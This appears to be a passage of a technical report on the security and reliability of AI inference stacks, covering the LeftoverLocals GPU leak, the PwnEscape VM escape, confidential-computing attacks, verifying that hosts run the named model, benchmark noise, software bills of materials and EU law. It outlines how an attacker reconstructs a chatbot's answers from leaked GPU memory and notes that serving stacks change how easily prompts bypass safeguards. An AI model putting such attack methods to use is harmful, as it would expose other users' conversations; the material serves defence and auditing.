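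Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers. The table combines its results with what the makers and Google had reported by January 2024, and with AMD's later fixes.

| Maker | Affected? | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protection, available from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
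| Imagination | Some GPUs | Software update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the makers | None needed |
| Intel | No leak observed | None reported |

NVIDIA's GPUs had leaked local memory in earlier academic research, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem.

### Reconstructing a chatbot's answer

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on a 7-billion-parameter language model running in llama.cpp on the AMD card. The model had about 33 layers, and the attacker's program could read up to 5.5 MB after each layer, or about 181 MB in total. Trail of Bits calls this the leak per query, but the total matches a single pass through the model, which produces one token.

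The attacker first had to find out which model the victim was using. The leaked data included about 80 MB of weights per pass, enough to recognise a public model. The attacker could then download the complete weights.

The last layer of the model calculates a score for every possible next token:

scores = W × h

W is a matrix of weights, and h is a short list of numbers that the earlier layers computed from the conversation. W took up about 128 MB, too much to steal from local memory, but the attacker already had it from the public file. h took up only about 4 KB and fitted in local memory, so the attacker could copy all of it. They could then do the same multiplication as the victim's GPU and get the same next token. Repeating this for each token revealed the answer as the model generated it.

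The copy had small errors. Some tokens were missing or repeated, and others were wrong but similar in meaning, such as the name of a different company. The text was still easy to understand.

Trail of Bits made the attack somewhat easier by replacing llama.cpp's own code for this multiplication, which left only partial results in local memory, with a more typical optimised version. Attacking the original code would have required more complicated mathematics. The attacker's program also had to run on the same GPU at the same time as the victim's. The method requires the model's weights, so it would not work in this form against a model whose weights are secret.

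### AMD's optional protection

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them. The mode is off by default because it slows down a GPU that several processes share. An administrator has to turn it on, so a server with an up-to-date driver may still be unprotected. Updates for some consumer cards were still due in October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure.

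AMD has since reported similar leaks in other kinds of GPU memory. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes data left in the GPU's main memory, which other processes could read until Linux 6.10 fixed the driver. AMD does not believe this affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. In May 2026, AMD (2026) listed a flaw in how GPU firmware cleans up shared registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation.

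### PwnEscape

Researchers also broke out of virtual machines in 2026. In June, Antipov (2026) reported on ITScape in *Арендовал виртуалку*. This Linux flaw had let a VM's user take over the host and had gone unnoticed for two years. PwnEscape is better documented because part of the attack worked on a live service.

Vercel, a cloud company, runs untrusted code, including code from AI agents, in small virtual machines called sandboxes. On 18 August 2026 it announced a challenge to break out of them, with $1 million in prizes. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how researchers at the security company pwn.ai found a flaw within three days. The researchers directed the search and checked the findings, while the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning about Linux's source code.

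The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code. Network packets carry a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Linux sometimes postpones calculating the checksum and records where to write it. A VM could influence that location, so the host could write the checksum over part of a packet it had already checked. As in the first toolkit flaw, the data changed after it was checked but before it was used.

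The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports the severity as 9.3 and separates what the researchers showed on Vercel's live service from what they showed in the laboratory:

- On the live service, each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and an attacker could keep sending packets.
- On the researchers' own machines, two packets could crash the host and every sandbox on it.
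- Also on their own machines, the researchers gained administrator rights on the host.

In a follow-up, Yibelo, in *Firecracker VM Escape*, describes taking over a test host from inside Firecracker, the VM software that Vercel uses.

Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and there was no sign of real attacks when the flaw became public on 15 October. The demonstrations involved sandboxes for running code, not GPU servers with models on them. But other cloud companies also rely on Linux to separate customers, and *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reports that some hosting companies had begun restarting their servers by 19 October to install the fix. The fix adds a check in five places. Its developer called it "a defence in depth measure" and noted that Linux still needed a fuller check where packets enter.

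### One virtual machine per customer

Wiz concludes from the toolkit flaws that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as a VM. If each customer had their own VM, someone who escaped from a container would control only the VM they had already rented.

A VM would also limit the damage from many flaws in the operating-system kernel. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw that let an ordinary user become administrator in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate. In a VM, the attacker would become administrator of the VM and would need another flaw to reach the host.

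PwnEscape is one such flaw. A VM also depends on the host's networking code, its simulated devices and the programs that set it up. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes a bug in Firecracker's set-up program, which starts with administrator rights. On machines with one type of processor, the program wrote to a file and changed its owner without checking that the path still led to the intended file. This resembles the mistake in NVIDIA's toolkit.

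Separate VMs still seem clearly safer than containers alone, because an attacker usually needs an additional flaw. Their main drawback for AI services is cost, since the simplest way to give a VM a GPU is to give it the whole GPU, which then sits partly idle if the customer runs a small model.

### Dividing a GPU in hardware

Some GPUs can be divided between customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, for example, splits certain data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores and share of memory. Users of different parts do not take turns on the same compute units, so one should not find another's data in local memory. Trail of Bits thought many cloud services might be safe from LeftoverLocals because they gave customers whole GPUs or separate parts, but it could not confirm this, since providers publish little about their systems.

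AMD's fixes give some reason for caution about isolation between VMs. As well as fixing leaks between ordinary processes, AMD released separate fixes for leaks between VMs on two data-centre GPUs, the MI210 and MI300X. Its May 2026 list also includes a flaw in the handling of a command for SR-IOV, a standard that lets several VMs share one device. The flaw could expose some of a driver's memory, but only to an attacker who already had high privileges, and AMD rated its severity at only 4.6.

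Dividing the GPU also does not protect against the toolkit flaws if the customers' containers still share one operating system. An operator who wants protection from both has to combine divided GPUs with separate VMs.

### Confidential computing

With VMs and divided GPUs, customers still have to trust the host and the company that runs it. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential computing mode in which the VM and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

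A customer can check remotely that this protection is on, a process called attestation. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded and signs it with a private key from the manufacturer:

report = sign(private key, software fingerprint + random number)

The customer chooses the random number, so the host cannot reuse an old report. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the expected software, the customer sends the model's weights or the prompts.

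This would limit the damage from a flaw like PwnEscape, because an attacker who read a protected VM's memory from the host would get only encrypted data. It would not by itself prevent a leak like LeftoverLocals, because a GPU has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them.

Attackers with physical access have defeated the protection. In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers used about $10 of equipment to alter the chip that reports a memory module's size. The processor then used two addresses for the same memory cells, which let the researchers tamper with protected VMs on AMD processors and fake an attestation report. AMD released firmware updates.

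TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is harder to fix. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data. Because Intel's and AMD's processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers could use the repetitions to recover private attestation keys. With such keys, a dishonest provider could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, including one with an NVIDIA GPU.

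Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such devices. That may be acceptable to a customer who worries mainly about other customers, since they cannot open the server. But the cloud provider's staff can open it, so the gap is serious for a customer who does not trust the provider.

Attestation also shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. An inference server that unpickles messages from untrusted senders would still produce a valid report.

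## Testing the system that is deployed

Attestation shows which software a server has loaded. To find out whether the server also gives the right answers, an assessor has to test the model together with its stack.

### Setting up the test

The assessor starts by freezing the configuration and writing it down. The record should include the exact weights file, the number format, the versions of the inference server, framework and driver, the type and number of accelerators, the prompt template and the sampling settings. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a lower score comes from the model or from an upgrade.

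The assessor then runs the same prompts on a trusted reference, which is a form of differential testing. A second copy of the deployed stack should match production exactly if both are deterministic, so any difference suggests a wrong setting, a misrouted request or a defective chip. But the copy has the same kernel and compiler bugs as production, so comparing the two won't reveal them. An independent implementation can, but the assessor has to allow for rounding differences.

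Test requests should take the same route to the model as customers' requests, or the test will miss routing faults like Anthropic's. The assessor should also use many separate connections at different times of day, since a thousand requests in one conversation might all reach the same healthy machine.

The assessor has to repeat the tests after every change to the stack. They are also worth repeating when nothing seems to have changed, because chips wear out and hosts do not always announce updates.

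### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a fault ruins 0.8% of answers, and the model normally scores 80% on a benchmark. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected the same share of Sonnet 4 requests, although some of those may still have received good answers. A fifth of the ruined answers would have been wrong anyway, so the score falls by

0.8% × 80% = 0.64 percentage points

If the assessor already knows the normal score, the number of questions needed to detect this fall is

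n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the normal score, 0.8, and p₁ is the score with the fault, 0.7936. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is about 31,000 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198, so the assessor would have to run it more than 150 times. A single run would have an 80% chance of detecting a fault only if the fault lowered the score by about 8 points.

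Exact comparison is far more efficient. If outputs are deterministic and every ruined answer differs from the reference, a single mismatch reveals the fault. The probability that 1,000 requests all miss it is

(1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

| What the assessor compares | Requests for an 80% chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|
| Score with a known baseline | about 31,000 |
| Score with a baseline that also has to be measured | about 62,000 on each system |
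| Exact outputs with a deterministic reference | about 200 |

All these figures depend on the fault affecting requests independently and at random, and affecting tests as often as ordinary use, but real faults often cluster. If a bug appears only at batch sizes that occur during busy hours, a test run at night will miss it, however many questions the test includes.

The score calculations also treat each answer as an independent draw with an 80% chance of being right. On a fixed set of questions, a model gets some right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so repeated scores vary less than the calculations imply, and somewhat fewer answers would be enough. NIST, the US standards agency, used results from 22 models to show that a more detailed statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in scores more precisely.

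Exact comparison has the stricter requirement that a healthy system's output always match the reference. Most inference servers do not meet this requirement because their rounding changes with batch size.

### Moonshot AI's checks on its hosts

Moonshot AI, the company that develops the open Kimi models, compares other companies' hosting services with its own. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* uses 4,000 requests in which the model can call a tool, such as a search function. One measure is whether the hosted model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service:

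F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls made on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls made on requests where the host also called a tool. The other measure is the share of the host's tool calls that follow the required format.

Even on Moonshot's own service, results vary between runs because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. For the K2 0905 model, F1 averaged 84% over repeated runs, and Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

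| Service or software | F1 | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

For another model, K2 Thinking, the share of correctly formatted tool calls ranged from 83% to 100% across hosts. The model called tools 3,657 times on one host, Chutes, compared with 1,958 times on Moonshot.

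A host can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Groq, for example, formatted every call correctly but often made calls on different requests. Moonshot advises hosts to force tool calls into the correct format, which would improve the format score even if the model's calculations stayed wrong. Moonshot has published only half of the test requests, so hosts cannot tune their systems to all of them.

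The results led to some fixes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make vLLM match Moonshot's results. It recommends versions of the Kimi models with updated chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text that the model reads. These templates come with the model, so part of the problem was in Moonshot's files.

On its own service, Moonshot also began enforcing the correct sampling settings for models that reason before they answer. With Kimi K2.6, it released a wider set of six checks. The first tests whether a host applies the requested settings, and a host must pass it before starting the others. One five-minute test checks for faults in image processing. Another uses the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which require long answers and can reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers.

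Kimi says it now gives hosts early access to new models, works with the developers of three inference servers on fixes, and plans to maintain a public leaderboard. It does not report before-and-after scores, so it is unclear how much the hosts have improved.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A customer can run similar checks without the developer's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two sets of answers, one from the service and one from the published weights. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token, then calculate

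distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two reference answers have 12 matching tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer have only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

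In simulations with 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical quantized or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at detecting a switch from fp32 to fp16. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model at a particular host. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than a completely different language model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

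*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the method much less reliable. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, no better than the false alarm rate of a standard test. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large, even with a reputable host, because their inference software differed. A positive result therefore shows that the answers differ, but the host may still be running the right weights.

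*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for dishonest hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and many, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. The test then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probabilities that the local model gives them. If both models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The tester sends each prompt to the service only once, so that repeated prompts don't reveal the test to the host.

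*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such tests from checks in which the host and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a server's random choices. Both should then choose nearly the same tokens, so the tester can check individual answers instead of comparing large samples. This works only if the host lets customers set or see the seed.

A host's own instructions to the model can also change the wording of its answers and cause a false alarm. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore offers the model several tools that do the same job and compares which one it picks, on the reasoning that extra instructions may change the text of an answer without changing the choice of tool. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) separates differences within one test period from drift between runs, and recommends reporting both because neither can replace the other.

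### Monitoring a service for changes

A customer who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare the service's current answers with its past ones, without a local copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over a day and checks for a sudden shift. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training.

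A study that monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. None of the 37 suspected changes has a confirmed cause. The method works only where a host reveals token probabilities, as was the case for 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts.

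A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output tokens alone. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next. At a temperature of zero, the server returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, because of rounding and changes in batch size. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the server returns the same token every time.

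The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Neither method shows whether a change made the model worse. They are most useful for helping an assessor decide when to run more resource-intensive tests.

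### Container memory and coding benchmarks

Benchmarks for coding agents also depend on a second stack, the container in which the model runs the programs it writes. The container's memory and processor limits can affect the model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out with typed commands. The same Claude model attempted the tasks with six different resource limits.

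With the limits set exactly at the benchmark's recommended values, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The system stopped any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. Without limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the model's score was 6 percentage points higher.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this gain. As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the model could now succeed with methods that needed a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing several large Python packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory before they had written any code,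 while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed.

Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

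Scores also vary when the resources stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. An assessor who runs such a benchmark once before and once after an upgrade could easily mistake this variation for a fault, or miss a real one.

### What evaluators record

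Government evaluators have begun to include the stack in their guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, the host, any known details of how the host runs the model, the test code version, the prompt templates and the sampling settings. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, and the guide draws on work by NIST and the UK AI Security Institute.

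The guide also warns that quantization, bugs in the inference engine or a wrong chat template may degrade a model without an obvious effect on its average score. It recommends comparing early results from an exploratory set of two to five questions with the developer's published scores. A set that small might reveal a server that produces nonsense, but it could not detect a loss of a few points.

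NIST published a draft guide in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI applied some of these ideas in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reported using H200 and B200 GPUs and the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score "to rule out the presence of inference or configuration errors". GPQA-Diamond has so few questions that a matching score can rule out only large errors.

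Epoch AI also tries to reproduce known scores before it trusts a host, and describes this as slow and expensive. The software between the evaluator and the model can affect scores as much as the host does. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that scores on one agent benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one.

Epoch AI's overall capability index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across hosts and other settings. This is sensible for estimating what the model can do, because a faulty host would otherwise make the model look weaker. But customers of a worse host will not get that performance.

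The most detailed records come from speed tests. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists 108 setups from June 2026 onwards. One entry gives the exact version of the weights, the number format, the vLLM build and its patches, how work is divided across eight GPUs, the GPUs' power limits, and the number of tokens the server predicts ahead. If a safety evaluation included a record like this, another team could rebuild most of the stack.

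### What testing costs

Exact comparison needs fewer requests, but it relies on deterministic kernels, and generation took about 60% longer with the ones from Thinking Machines. An operator could use deterministic kernels only for tests, but customers would then be using different kernels from the ones that passed. If the operator also ran the deterministic kernels on a few production machines, customers served by those machines would be using the tested kernels, but the other machines would remain untested.

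Outside assessors usually cannot choose the kernels. They see only what the host returns, and the host can limit that further. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there. A dishonest host could also recognise test prompts and send them to a better model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues cite an early system that needed several minutes to create a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Faster methods need the host's cooperation.

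Moonshot's full set of checks uses about 240 GPU-hours. A host that repeated it for each new version of vLLM, which come out every two weeks, would use over 6,000 GPU-hours a year on one model. The host could use much less compute by comparing a few hundred outputs after every update and running the full set only after a mismatch or a major change. But the short test might not include long answers or images, so it could miss faults that affect only those.

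The benchmark can change between tests too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and correcting them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. The paper also notes that test environments drift as the outside software they rely on changes. An assessor therefore has to save the test environment as well as the model's configuration, or rerun the old system alongside the new one.

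### Applying a safety result to another stack

If a model passes a safety evaluation on stack A, the result may also apply to stack B. For the same set of prompts,

harm rate on B ≤ harm rate on A + share of prompts on which A and B give different answers

This is true because every harmful answer on B either matches A's answer, and so is already counted in A's harm rate, or differs from it. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answers on A. A's true harm rate is then probably below 0.3%. If B gives exactly the same answers to all 1,000, the share of all prompts on which the two differ is probably also below 0.3%, so B's harm rate is probably below 0.6%.

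The same calculation is of little use when the stacks round differently. For one model that Yuan and colleagues tested in bf16, changing the hardware settings changed the text of most answers. Most of those differences were probably harmless, but the evaluator cannot confirm that with the formula and has to repeat the safety tests on B.

The few available measurements suggest that testing the deployed system is worthwhile. Pape and colleagues found that the inference server can affect how easily prompts bypass a model's safeguards. Durner, a developer, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on two setups and reports security results that sometimes differed by 10 points or more. One setup used a consumer GPU with Hugging Face's Transformers library, and the other used a data-centre GPU with vLLM. Because both the hardware and the software changed, the comparison does not show which caused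 the difference.

A safety score measured on another stack is therefore reasonable evidence about large differences, such as whether a model refuses most dangerous requests or almost none, but weak evidence that harmful answers are very rare or that a model stays just below a threshold. Even if two stacks match exactly on ordinary prompts, that is little evidence of how they compare when an attacker searches for inputs on which they disagree, as in the compiler backdoors.

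## Component inventories, standards and law

The configuration record that an assessor makes before testing is also the start of an inventory. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable version of such a record, which a company can search whenever someone discloses a new vulnerability.

### What a bill of materials contains

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies, sets out 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, licence, identifiers and dependencies, plus a hash and the algorithm that produced it. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The other nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when, and whether they worked from the source code or the finished program.

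A component inventory should cover indirect dependencies as well as direct ones, and each new release should come with a new inventory. Authors who leave a field empty should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. Most tools use either the SPDX or the CycloneDX format.

A scanner matches the identifiers against public advisories. For version 0.7.2 of the Python package vLLM, one identifier is `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.7.2`. The name matches the advisory for the first Mooncake flaw, and the version is in the affected range:

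0.6.5 ≤ 0.7.2 < 0.8.0

The scanner therefore reports the flaw. This works only if the advisory is accurate. The CVE record for the 2026 flaw in Transformers lists old versions as affected even though they lack the faulty code, so their users get a false alarm. Linux distributors cause similar false alarms when they add a security fix to an old version and keep its main version number.

A component's producer can correct such errors in a VEX document (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which states whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product.

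### What the AI versions add

An ordinary SBOM can list PyTorch but isn't designed to record a model's training data or known weaknesses. CycloneDX added machine-learning models as a type of component in 2023, with a model card that describes the architecture, training data, performance and limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for hyperparameters, training information, performance metrics and safety risk.

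The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a common list of minimum elements for AI component inventories in May. Its seven groups of fields cover the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The model fields include any parent models and a hash of the weights. The infrastructure fields cover firmware, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments, and link to a separate hardware bill of materials if one exists.

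These fields cover most of the stack, but none is specifically for compiler settings, the number format used in calculations or whether ECC is on. Each of these has mattered in at least one of the failures or attacks described earlier. The G7 list is a voluntary minimum, so anyone writing an inventory can add them. The working group also says that an inventory alone is not enough and that companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

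### The entries for a small chatbot

Suppose a company set up a chatbot on one rented server in early 2025 and has not updated it since. The table lists the main entries in the chatbot's bill of materials and gives examples of public advisories that match them.

| Entry | Example of a match | What the entry cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, with hash | None | A hidden backdoor |
| Transformers 4.48.2 | CVE-2026-4372 (false alarm) | Unknown bugs |
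| vLLM 0.7.2 | CVE-2025-30165 | Code copied from other projects |
| PyTorch 2.5.1 | CVE-2025-32434 | Operators that give wrong results |
| cuBLAS 12.4 | None | What the closed-source code contains |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.17.4 | CVE-2025-23266 | How the company configured it |
| NVIDIA driver 550 | None | Missing checks that nobody has reported |
| Linux 6.8 | CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Whether the distributor has added the fix |
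| GPU firmware | None | Unknown bugs |
| RTX A6000 GPU | None | Whether this particular chip is defective |

"None" means only that this example includes no match, since a real scan would probably find many more.

The gap left by copied code is the easiest of these to reduce. CISA suggests that authors list borrowed code as if it were a separate component derived from the original, which requires somebody to know that the code was copied. If SGLang's developers had listed the file they adapted from vLLM this way, the advisory about vLLM's unsafe network pattern could have prompted a check of SGLang too.

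Checking a component inventory against published advisories cannot find a bug that nobody has reported. The compiler bug that degraded Claude had no advisory while it was affecting users, so even a perfect inventory of Anthropic's servers would not have exposed it.

A defective GPU has the same model number and firmware as a healthy one, so listing these doesn't reveal the defect. A hardware list with serial numbers would help a company find a chip after a test has shown that it is faulty, or check others from the same delivery. The hash of the weights is computed from the stored file, so it doesn't reveal a bit flip in GPU memory that changes the running model.

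### Deciding what to fix first

Assessors usually start with the severity score and then ask whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. For the chatbot, that second question changes the picture considerably:

| Flaw | Severity | Can an attacker reach it on this server? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | 9.3 | Only if someone loads an untrusted model file |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Only if the server uses CDI and runs an untrusted image |
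| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | No, because the model runs on one machine |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | 7.8 | No, because this version predates the faulty code |

If employees try out models from strangers on this server, the PyTorch flaw is the most urgent of the four. None of them is urgent if employees load only one safetensors file that they have already checked. Adding a second server to run a larger model could expose the vLLM flaw, so the assessor should record the reason for each decision and review it after every change to the system.

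Evidence of real attacks can make a flaw a top priority. CISA keeps a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the Ray flaw became urgent when it was listed there, nine months after its disclosure. A separate scoring system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence of safety, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone detects an attack.

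Bugs that only make a model's answers wrong, like the vLLM bug that affected Gemma 3, need a separate ranking. To rank them, an assessor has to estimate how many answers are affected and what people use those answers for.

### Who has to keep an inventory

Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, affect the stack. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable shortly before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The new AI Act dates in the table come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and the Cyber Resilience Act dates come from ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

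| Requirement | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | The same manufacturers, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | 11 December 2027 |
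| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Published December 2025 |
| NIST's AI profile and overlays | Voluntary for most organisations | First drafts in 2025 |
| Australia's supply-chain guidance | Nobody | Published 16 October 2025 |

### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A miscompiled kernel or a defective GPU seems to fit this description, but the article does not mention frameworks, drivers or chips, and does not require a bill of materials.

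How much testing the EU AI Act requires of frameworks, hardware and operating systems will depend largely on technical standards that European committees are still writing. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

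The article also applies only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would usually fall outside it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is much more specific about dependencies. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not compromise their product. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in their own product, and share any fix they write. A manufacturer whose product contained an inference server with an unfixed vulnerability could not simply wait for the maintainers to respond.

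They must also draw up a machine-readable bill of materials that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu. The list doesn't have to be public, but market authorities can request it, according to the glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*.

This minimum is lower than CISA's, which includes indirect dependencies. In the AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, lists limited to direct dependencies would cover only about 40% of the packages.

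Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents. A manufacturer that learns someone has exploited a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which runs the reporting platform, the duty also covers products sold before the rest of the act applies.

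Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still deal with the flaw, and must tell the component's maintainer unless it can confirm that the maintainer already knows.

The act's biggest gap for AI is that it covers products, and many AI models are offered as services. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a web browser. It covers a chatbot app that people install on their phones, and also the server behind the app if the app's manufacturer developed that service and the app needs it to work. Two companies could therefore run the same model on identical stacks and have different duties. Larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate law, the NIS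 2 Directive.

### How the act treats open-source projects

Most of the stack's open-source developers will not count as manufacturers under the act, which exempts people who contribute code to a project they don't control. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that software counts as placed on the market if its supplier charges for it or uses it to make money from other products or services. An individual who publishes free software without making money from it in this way is outside the act.

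Stewards fall in between. They are organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, help developers handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. Their reporting duties start only in December 2027.

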